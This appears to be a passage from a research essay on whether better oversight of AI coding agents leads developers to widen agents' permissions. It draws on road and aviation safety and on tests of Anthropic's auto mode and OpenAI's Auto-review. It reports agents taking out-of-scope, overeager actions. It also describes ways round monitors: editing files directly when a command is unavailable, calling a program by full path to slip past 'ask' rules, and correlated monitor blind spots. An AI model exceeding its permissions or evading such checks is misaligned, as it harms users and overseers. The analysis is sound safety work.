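In the best-known experiment, described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied Munich taxi drivers who had been randomly assigned to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Random assignment matters because cautious people might otherwise choose the safer car. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving behavior in 1985 and 1986.

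Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than taxis without them, though the difference was small enough to be chance. According to Vrolix, their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and forced other road users into more evasive maneuvers. If one counts accidents, this riskier driving offset all of the brakes' benefit. But Evans points out in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the total harm probably fell, which would make the offset only partial by that measure.

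Other studies of anti-lock brakes have had mixed results on whether drivers change how they drive. On the road between Oslo and its airport, taxis with the brakes drove 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, lent six instrumented cars to drivers for two months at a time, with the anti-lock brakes working for only one month, and found no significant difference in how they drove. Taxi drivers gain more from arriving sooner, and a month may be too short for an ordinary driver to learn what the brakes can do.

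Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the one ahead, is a closer comparison to an AI agent because the driver hands over part of the task. In one experiment that Vrolix describes, 18 drivers on a closed track had to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front. With the system on, they reacted within a safe time about a third less often. In another, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed, though they had been driving no faster or closer than usual. They had become less ready to take over, but a study that measured only speed and distance would have found no compensation.

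The strongest evidence of compensation may come from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found signs of the same response to a head-and-neck restraint that NASCAR made compulsory in 2001. Trammell attributes this to how much a racing driver gains from going slightly faster. Still, more crashes do not prove that riskier driving cancelled the whole safety benefit, because better-protected drivers are hurt less in a crash.

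Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things and partly because they studied different safety devices. Vrolix reports that studies commonly find drivers respond more to devices that prevent crashes than to devices that reduce injuries. Drivers can feel the difference better brakes make every day, but they may never see an airbag open. Some airbag evidence doesn't fit this pattern, however, since injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of 21 models after airbags became standard in them.

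People also differ in how they respond to safer technology. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, which uses Israeli police records, found that newer safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets, but only among drivers who also had parking tickets. An average can hide a strong response from a minority, and this may also be true of engineers who use a coding agent.

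### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

Regulators deliberately let twin-engine airliners fly riskier routes as engines improved, under an arrangement called ETOPS (originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes). Anti-lock brakes, by contrast, were not fitted to let taxis take corners faster.

From 1953, US rules generally required twin-engine planes to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, calculated at their speed on one engine. This ruled out many direct ocean routes. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance that let approved airlines fly up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180. A 2007 regulation made even longer distances possible. Each extension came with a lower limit on how often engines could shut down in flight, measured across the worldwide fleet of that aircraft type.

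The last column of the table shows how often a twin-engine plane would lose both engines if it always flew at the edge of its permitted range, its engines only just met the limit, and they failed independently. The 330-minute figure is an example of a longer diversion.

| Longest diversion | US guidance or rule | Shutdown limit per 1,000 engine hours | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
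| 60 minutes | 1953 | No ETOPS limit | – |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

At the 120-minute limit, each engine has a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping in any given hour, so the chance that one of the two stops in that hour is 1 in 10,000. The other engine must then run for up to two hours, and its chance of failing in that time is also 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these gives one double failure per 100 million flight hours, or ten per billion.

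Raising the limit from 120 to 180 minutes makes the diversion 50% longer. But the risk of both engines failing depends on the square of the shutdown rate, so cutting that rate from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the risk by more than the longer diversion raises it. Airlines could fly about four times as many of these hours before the expected number of double failures returned to its old level.

The FAA's 1988 guidance also normally required an airline to fly for about a year under the 120-minute limit before moving to 180. The Boeing 777 was an exception. The FAA approved it for 180 minutes as it entered service in 1995, based on its design and an extensive test program. The developer of a new agent likewise has to rely on evidence gathered in advance instead of a record of actual use.

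Airlines have flown millions of extended flights under ETOPS without losing an aircraft to two unrelated engine failures, and twin-engine aircraft have replaced most three- and four-engine airliners on long routes. This record doesn't cleanly measure the effect of ETOPS, because engines were improving anyway and the approvals also required better backup power and longer-lasting protection against cargo fires. Some of the growth also just replaced other air travel, since many of the passengers would otherwise have crossed the ocean in an aircraft with more engines. But the case shows that use can expand enormously without cancelling out the safety gain, at least when somebody requires evidence of safety before allowing the expansion.

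The most serious scare came from a failure that the shutdown rate could not predict. In 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon developed a fuel leak at one engine after a maintenance error. The crew did not recognize the leak and opened a valve that let fuel from the other side drain out through the leak. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft glided to a landing in the Azores. All 306 people on board survived.

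Regulators already knew that engines could fail together. In 1983, all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil near Miami because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The ETOPS rules therefore restrict a mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. An airline whose engine shutdown rate rises above a set level must also look for common causes and report to the FAA.

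### Which lessons apply to agents

Under ETOPS, airlines could not fly beyond their approved distance, however much they trusted their engines. Drivers, by contrast, choose their own speed, and companies that use agents mostly choose their own permissions. ETOPS is therefore good evidence of what enforced thresholds can do. It is poor evidence of how people behave when they set their own limits, and the road studies are more useful for that question.

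Drivers and pilots are also in the vehicle when it crashes. An engineer who gives an agent access to the order database might lose her job if something goes wrong, but her customers lose their orders or their private data. She may therefore be less cautious than a driver to begin with, and so have less caution to relax, but more of the harm from expanding the agent's permissions would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

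The biggest difference between AI agents and these earlier technologies may be how fast use can grow. The Oslo taxi drivers shortened their following distance by about a fifth, and airlines had to buy aircraft and train crews before they could fly new routes. A company can start ten times as many agents in an afternoon, so small offsets on the road are weak evidence that offsets will be small for agents. Agents also gather experience quickly. A thousand of them running at once log a year of operation in under nine hours, but if they are all doing the same kind of task, that experience is of little use in predicting how they would handle a different one.

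Independent failures are harder to achieve with agents than with engines. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of 1,000 and its monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the type of mistake, one task in 10,000 causes damage. But if the agent and monitor are built on similar models and both mistake the live database for the test copy, the monitor could approve nearly all of those mistakes, and the rate would be close to one in 1,000. Copies of the same agent could also make the same mistake at many companies on the same day.

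An engine shutdown is hard to overlook, so regulators could base a threshold on it. But if an agent and its monitor both misclassify a dangerous action as harmless, the action will not be blocked, and a team that counts only blocked actions will underestimate the failure rate it uses to set permissions.

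## Tests of automated approval against human approval

A team that lets its agent do more because of a new monitor is relying on the monitor being better than the check it replaced. For coding agents, that check was usually a person clicking "approve". Anthropic and OpenAI published error rates for automated replacements in 2026, and Anthropic also tested its system directly against people.

### How the two systems work

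Anthropic calls its system auto mode. As Anthropic describes it, an action that the agent proposes can pass through up to three steps.

1. Always-allowed actions. Claude Code immediately runs anything that cannot change the system, such as reading or searching files, and anything that matches a rule the user wrote in advance. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would allow almost anything, such as a rule permitting every Python command.
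2. Edits inside the project. The agent can create and change files in the project folder without a check, because programmers can review and undo those edits later.
3. The classifier. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model. The model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

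The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the tool output because that is where prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, usually arrive. But without the tool output, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

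In Codex, the second model reviews the agent's requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer is also a Codex agent. It gets a shortened transcript that includes tool output, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. When it refuses a request, it gives its reasons, and Codex tells the first agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a refusal for one exact action, but the reviewer checks that action again and can still refuse it.

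OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same size, so the agent gains no new permissions, but it still gains autonomy.

Both systems leave ordinary edits to project files unchecked. If the online shop's agent introduced a new billing error while fixing the old one, neither would review the edit.

### Published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported auto mode's results on three sets of actions. The table gives the error rate after the classifier's first answer alone and after both answers.

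| Actions tested | Type of error | First answer only | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second answer cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first had blocked. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because it wanted auto mode to replace bypass mode without bringing back the interruptions.

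The 17 per cent figure matters most for everyday accidents but is also the least certain. It reflects about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

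OpenAI's figures from April look better. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That last figure drops to 90.2 per cent when attacks that delete or tamper with data are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

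The miss rates for overeager actions, 10 per cent for OpenAI's reviewer and 17 per cent for Anthropic's, are not directly comparable, because OpenAI made up its cases and Anthropic collected real ones. OpenAI measured Auto-review's approval rate on requests that users had already approved. The rate shows that Auto-review seldom refuses what users approve, but some of those users may have approved carelessly, and then a refusal would have been right.

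Outside red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested auto mode for Anthropic. In one test, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In another, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the injections and auto mode had very little to stop.

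### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval, a comparison missing from the figures above. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command didn't run anything harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

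The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier caught 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
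| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. Using both checks would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught alone. People blocked 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but just 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

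People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

The experiment differed from real work in ways that could bias its results in either direction. The testers had nothing at stake because they were working on someone else's practice code. A developer whose own customers' orders were in danger would presumably read more closely. She would also know the project, and might quickly see that the agent was about to delete the wrong table. On the other hand, the testers probably did better than they would have in real work, because they knew they were under evaluation and every dangerous command produced a prompt. Real developers often switch prompts off for whole classes of commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority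 of Codex users at OpenAI allowed anything beginning with the word "python". One had told Codex always to allow a command that launches another copy of Codex with no approvals.

Each tester faced only one planted command, so the experiment gives a good average but little information about how people differ. Perhaps one developer in ten catches nearly everything and the rest almost nothing. Anthropic's announcement does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they were the kind that auto mode is built to block. It also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier can catch many harmful commands by blocking a large share of all commands, although the 0.4 per cent figure from March suggests that auto mode does not do this, at least on ordinary work.

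The experiment also compares automated approval with the average reviewer, who was hardly reviewing. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users review risky changes to production themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment, because sitting down to read one database change is a different job from clicking through the fifty-first prompt of the afternoon. But a team should not assume that its own reviewers are careful.

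Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The outside vendor makes the count of approvals more credible, but Anthropic still had an interest in which commands were chosen and which results were published. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, agreed on his blog the next day that automated approval is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have run. He was less convinced by the prompt-injection results and asked for independent confirmation. He worried, for example, about a software package with instructions to download model files before running the tests, using a program that actually steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop that, and preferred to keep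 agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### People can do much better

An independent experiment found a much smaller gap between people and an automated reviewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, shopping and similar errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action themselves. A second had an AI model review the actions. The third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

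The people who wrote rules did worst, stopping 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or about 40 per cent. The group that had to approve each action stopped about 60 per cent (20.1 percentage points more than the rule writers), and the automated reviewer stopped about 54 per cent (14.5 points more). With so few participants, the difference between those two is too small to mean much. A human catch rate of 60 per cent is still far higher than one of 14 per cent.

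Differences in set-up probably explain most of this. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, on matters they understood, and had practiced on examples first. They should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers reviewed shell commands, nearly all of them harmless. That is much closer to a developer's normal work, so Anthropic's result is probably the better guide for coding agents. But the human miss rate clearly depends on the setting, so there is no single rate for a new monitor to beat. A team gains a lot from automated approval if it replaces fifty reflexive clicks an hour, but may gain nothing if it replaces a short daily list of plainly worded decisions.

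### Approval fatigue

*Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* gives the usual explanation for why people approve dangerous actions, which is that attention is limited and every unnecessary question uses some of it up. It describes two hypothetical guards for the same agent. One asks a person about five actions, and the person reads each request carefully. The other asks about hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the person is clicking "approve" without reading, so a malicious action gets through.

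The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment fits this account. However, testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless Anthropic chose the position of the planted prompt at random, the group that saw it late may have contained more people who were careless from the start.

Fatigue within a session also cannot fully explain these approvals, because people approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much reason to be tired. Some may have brought the habit from other work, and others may not have understood the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, because it showed a command but not what the command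 would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help much.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners checked an agent more or less closely depending on how risky and important the task was, how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. A developer who has approved the same kind of command thirty times may trust the agent with it, or she may have been in a hurry each time. A system that learns from her approvals would widen the agent's permissions in either case.

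Yan's results cast some doubt on whether asking people fewer questions improves their decisions, as it should if fatigue were the main problem. Participants who wrote rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who had to approve every action, but they let through more of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the hard decisions back to themselves, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. This does not refute the fatigue account, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody, but it does suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to help people make good decisions.

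People can also defer to an agent on questions they have thought about. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. The evaluation required several choices between two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip decided which answer each analyst's agent would favor. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that participants chose the answer their agent favored on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

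The trial did not test whether anyone would notice a dangerous command, and since both answers were reasonable, following the agent was not a mistake. The trial is still relevant to a proposal that often accompanies automated approval, in which a model checks individual commands and people review plans and results. Claude Code users reject a good share of plans, but Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while resting on choices its author barely considered. A plan for restructuring the shop's database could have the same problem.

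### When nobody has stated the limits

Independent tests of automated approval have produced far worse results than the developers' own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 routine tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what was permitted. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never examines. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. Of the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3 per cent of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9 per cent of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent to their deliberately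 ambiguous tasks and do not consider the two results contradictory.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on the same tasks, along with Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. Claude Code approved 54 per cent of the out-of-scope actions, Codex 93 per cent and Qwen Code 80 per cent. The systems blocked legitimate actions at almost the same rate as out-of-scope ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

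The reason was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own, but nobody told the agent or the classifier. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and had each system judge the same actions again.

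| System | Out-of-scope actions missed, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from those in the original runs because the systems' answers can vary from run to run. Codex's range covers two attempts.

The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were more complete and accurate than most users' will be.

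More capable models did not make up for unclear limits. With a stronger reviewer, Codex missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but the stronger model had refused to answer every request that reached the second step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions with the stronger model, up from 23. Some errors remained even after the systems knew the limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

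These results are less independent than they look, because both teams used Ji and colleagues' benchmark, whose tasks are deliberately ambiguous. Neither team asked people to judge the same actions. This is an unusual case where I expect a person to do relatively well, because the user who asked for the cleanup knows whose files she meant. The classifier reads every request and is not affected by fatigue, but it lacks the information she left out. However, according to Anthropic's experiment, she will usually click "approve" before using what she knows.

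### Testing with the work held fixed

Automated approval therefore looks like a large improvement over people clicking "approve" out of habit when the danger is plain from the command itself, but a much smaller one when the danger depends on unwritten rules. Dangers of the second kind may become more common when a team moves its agent from a test copy to shared production systems. The same classifier could then have a miss rate several times higher than the 11 per cent in Anthropic's experiment.

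None of these experiments could show whether better oversight leads people to give agents more autonomy. The researchers chose the tasks, the permissions and usually the dangerous actions, then compared what each approver caught. Fixing these conditions made the comparison fair, but it also meant that no tester could respond to a better check by leaving the agent to run overnight or giving it the password to the order database. To measure that response, an experimenter would have to give the better monitor to randomly chosen teams, let every team set its own permissions, and record what they granted over the following months.

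## How developers widened permissions as oversight improved

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from the companies that set the defaults. Their announcements, documentation and release notes show what changed, when, and for which customers. The reasons they give for the changes deserve more suspicion, because a company that removes an approval step will want the change to look safe.

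Better oversight may be the reason a company gives agents more autonomy, if it has a better monitor and so decides to let them do more. It may be a condition, if the company wants faster agents anyway but waits until a monitor is good enough. Or it may only be a justification, if users had already stopped checking their agents and the company cites the monitor when it makes that practice official. Only the first two produce the expansion effect, because in those cases agents would have had less autonomy without the better monitor.

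| Date | Change | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Claude Code asks before each file write and shell command | Everyone, by default |
| October 2025 | Claude Code gains a sandbox | Users who turn it on |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode begins as a preview | Team plan, opt-in |
| Late April 2026 | Codex gains Auto-review | Users who choose it |
| Early June 2026 | Auto mode reaches Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Opt-in |
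| 10 July 2026 | Auto mode leaves preview | All Claude Code users, opt-in |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default | Individual and Team plans |
| Late September 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor | All plans and clouds, unless someone has set another mode |
| Planned for late October 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans |
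| 23 November 2026 | Claude can approve some finished code changes | Beta, where a team's policy allows it |

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic called Claude Code's default permissions "purposefully conservative" when it launched the preview in March. Users who disliked the permission prompts could turn on the sandbox or bypass mode. Anthropic considered the sandbox safe but laborious to use, since users had to configure it for each new capability, and bypass mode unsafe in most situations. It meant auto mode to be a middle path that allowed longer tasks with fewer interruptions.

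At that stage, the main reason for auto mode was convenience, and Anthropic claimed only that it was less risky than bypass mode. The company still advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage.

Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that auto mode became generally available in July and became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic's main reasons were that the classifier had caught more dangerous commands than people did in tests, and that auto mode made it practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks. Anthropic wanted the change because of the long tasks and thought it acceptable because of the test results, so better oversight was mainly a condition for the change.

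That condition seems to have been real. Bypass mode, which gives an agent more autonomy than auto mode does, was available the whole time, and Anthropic could have made it the default if it had cared only about speed. Instead, it kept manual approval until it had a classifier and several months of tests.

This condition was not very demanding. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In its experiment, such users caught about 14 per cent of dangerous commands, so a classifier that caught 20 per cent would also have passed. Auto mode did far better than that, but the standard gets easier to meet as people get more careless. The engine shutdown limits for twin-engine aircraft were fixed numbers, so they did not have this weakness.

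Oversight also improved between the preview and the default. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier had also begun checking whether code was going to a public or private destination and whether a command might discard unsaved work.

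Over the same months, Anthropic's advice became more permissive. In its August announcement, Anthropic dropped the recommendation to use auto mode in isolated environments and recommended personal review only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It also began starting most people's sessions in auto mode. These changes are the clearest sign in Anthropic's documents that it expanded permissions, because both autonomy and stakes rose soon after the oversight improved.

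### Enterprise and cloud customers

In August, auto mode stayed opt-in on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, on its API (which lets other software use Claude) and on the big cloud platforms, where Anthropic (2026) had first offered it in June. Anthropic said this was to give administrators time to review the change. It did not suggest that the classifier was less suitable for these customers, and their administrators could adopt auto mode early or turn it off.

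That exception has mostly ended. Anthropic's release notes show that it stopped charging these customers for the classifier's computing on 19 September, as it had already done for individual plans. This removed one incentive to skip the check by using bypass mode. About a week later, version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes the change as covering every plan and provider, and Anthropic's current documentation no longer limits the default to particular plans. Organizations that had set a different mode keep it.

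The classifier was still changing at the time. On 15 September, Anthropic switched cloud customers to a version that runs locally, and four days later it made the server version the default again. Anthropic's published error rates predate both changes, so cloud customers could not be sure the rates applied to the classifier they were about to use.

The next extension went beyond coding. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organizations switched, so an Enterprise customer could already have auto mode as the default in the terminal but not yet in other apps.

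Anthropic says that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the data in its announcement covers only Claude Code. The case for the change is therefore weaker in other apps. Most people can tell whether an email is going to the wrong person, even though few can judge a shell command at a glance. In Yan's experiment with email and shopping tasks, people who approved each action did about as well as an automated reviewer. Some users of these apps may have provided a useful check that the new default removes.

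### Codex and the permissions of employees

Before Auto-review, Codex users either approved each request to leave the sandbox or chose Full Access, which removes the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI first tested Auto-review on real and synthetic actions, then gave it to its own staff, and released it publicly in late April. By 30 April, it accounted for most of the text that the Codex desktop app processed inside the company. OpenAI saw the growing share as a reason to be confident about making the mode more widely available.

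Popularity among staff is good evidence that the reviewer did not get in their way, but much weaker evidence of safety, because employees may never notice a dangerous action that the reviewer wrongly approved. Measuring usage by the amount of text also gives more weight to long sessions, which Auto-review is meant for.

Trębacz and colleagues describe oversight in all three roles. They give it as a reason when they write that Auto-review makes them more confident about running long tasks unattended. They treat it as a condition in wanting clear evaluations before using Auto-review even internally, and as a justification in reporting that frustrated users were switching to Full Access. The sequence of events best supports its role as a condition, since the tests came before each release. Trębacz and colleagues also complain about agents that stop every few minutes to wait for permission, so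 OpenAI, like Anthropic, had an obvious motive unrelated to safety.

Auto-review gave Codex more autonomy without changing its permissions, but OpenAI hopes to widen those too. Trębacz and colleagues write that agents should one day be trusted with "the same level of permissions as employees". They say this will not be possible until both the monitors and the agents become better at resisting attacks and avoiding errors of judgment. They place this in the far future, but add in a footnote that this may mean as soon as late 2026.

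This is an explicit plan for the expansion effect, in which developers improve oversight first and then widen permissions. But Trębacz and colleagues do not say what miss rate would be low enough. The comparison with employees is also imprecise, because an online shop's accountant and its database administrator have very different permissions.

Smaller expansions can happen without any announcement. When a reviewer handles too many mundane requests, OpenAI advises users to widen the sandbox slightly instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. It recommends narrow additions, such as one extra folder or one specific test command, which the agent can then use without review. It also suggests that users ask Codex to analyze past reviews before they change its permissions. That could lead to better-chosen permissions, but the agent would be helping to decide its own limits.

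Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and introduced automated approval within about a month of each other. Each may have been responding partly to the other, so the two cases are not independent evidence that better monitors lead to more autonomy.

### Were the prompts making people less safe?

Both companies defend automated approval by arguing that constant prompts led people to use bypass mode or approve actions carelessly. If so, much of the apparent expansion in permissions was automated approval replacing those practices.

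A new default, however, mainly affects people who never chose one. In August, Claude Code users who had set a different default, including bypass mode, were asked at most once whether to switch. Users with a pinned default saw no change. The change most affected users still on manual approval, but the defense was mainly about other users.

The defense is more convincing for people who had kept manual approval in name only. Those with very broad "allow" rules gained a check, because auto mode suspends such rules. Others might soon have given up on the prompts and switched to bypass mode. But a developer who read every request lost a working check unless she switched back to manual approval.

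Anthropic has also encouraged people to move away from manual approval. In September it added a recommendation to Claude Code's usage report that estimates how many of a user's recent prompts auto mode could have handled. This helps people who approve everything by reflex, but they can't learn from the estimate which prompts deserved attention. Organizations worried mainly about bypass mode have a more direct option, a setting that disables it. Engineers might respond with broad rules or other tools, so automated approval could still be the better solution.

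### Which limits remained

Some limits remain however much autonomy the agent has. Anthropic documents that a rule forbidding an action applies in every mode, including bypass mode. In auto mode, Claude Code still asks a person about any tool the user has marked "ask" and any connection to an outside service that an organization has marked the same way. In Codex, requests to control a desktop application still go to the user.

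The advice to review high-stakes production changes is weaker, because a developer who has gone home can review a change only if the agent stops and waits for her. She could write an "ask" rule that makes the agent stop before it runs the command that updates the live shop. But Aleinikov points out that such rules match a command as written, so an agent can get past one by calling the program by its full path. He regards only the operating system's sandbox as a real boundary.

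Anthropic's release notes show that it tightened some checks and loosened others after August. In September it stopped the classifier from automatically approving attempts to collect cloud credentials or evade network controls, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. It also began sending read-only and sandboxed shell commands to the classifier wherever the check runs on a server. These commands had previously run without classifier review.

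Other changes gave agents more freedom. Since September, agents using Chrome in auto mode have skipped the browser extension's own check of each site once the classifier approves an action. In November, Anthropic let Claude in auto mode turn on "mods", extensions to Claude Code that it has written itself, without asking the user. The tools that mods call no longer trigger prompts either, even if the user has an "ask" rule for them, though outright prohibitions still apply. The same release raised the number of messages a desktop session can send to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user from 10 to 20.

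The browser change clearly replaced an older check with a better monitor. The doubled message limit is harder to attribute to oversight because the release notes give no reason for it. Changes that appear only in a list of updates get far less attention than an announced new default, but together they can also increase exposure considerably.

Developers sometimes increase autonomy without improving oversight. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a 1 July release that gave users 60 seconds to answer when the agent asked for input. If nobody answered, the agent carried on. A timer does not detect dangerous actions, so this added autonomy would not count toward the expansion effect. In September, Anthropic added a safer timer for dangerous deletion commands. In auto mode and bypass mode, Claude Code now waits two minutes for an answer, then refuses the command and suggests that the agent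 rewrite it. Unattended work can still continue, as it could with the July timer, but the new timer also protects the user's files.

### Approving finished code

Even when nobody approves an agent's individual commands, a person can inspect the finished work. Programmers usually do this by reviewing a colleague's pull request before it joins the main program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a product that can take over part of this review. One component reviews the pull request, and another fixes the problems that reviewers or automated tests find. A third, called Claude Approvals, can approve routine changes if the team's written policy allows it.

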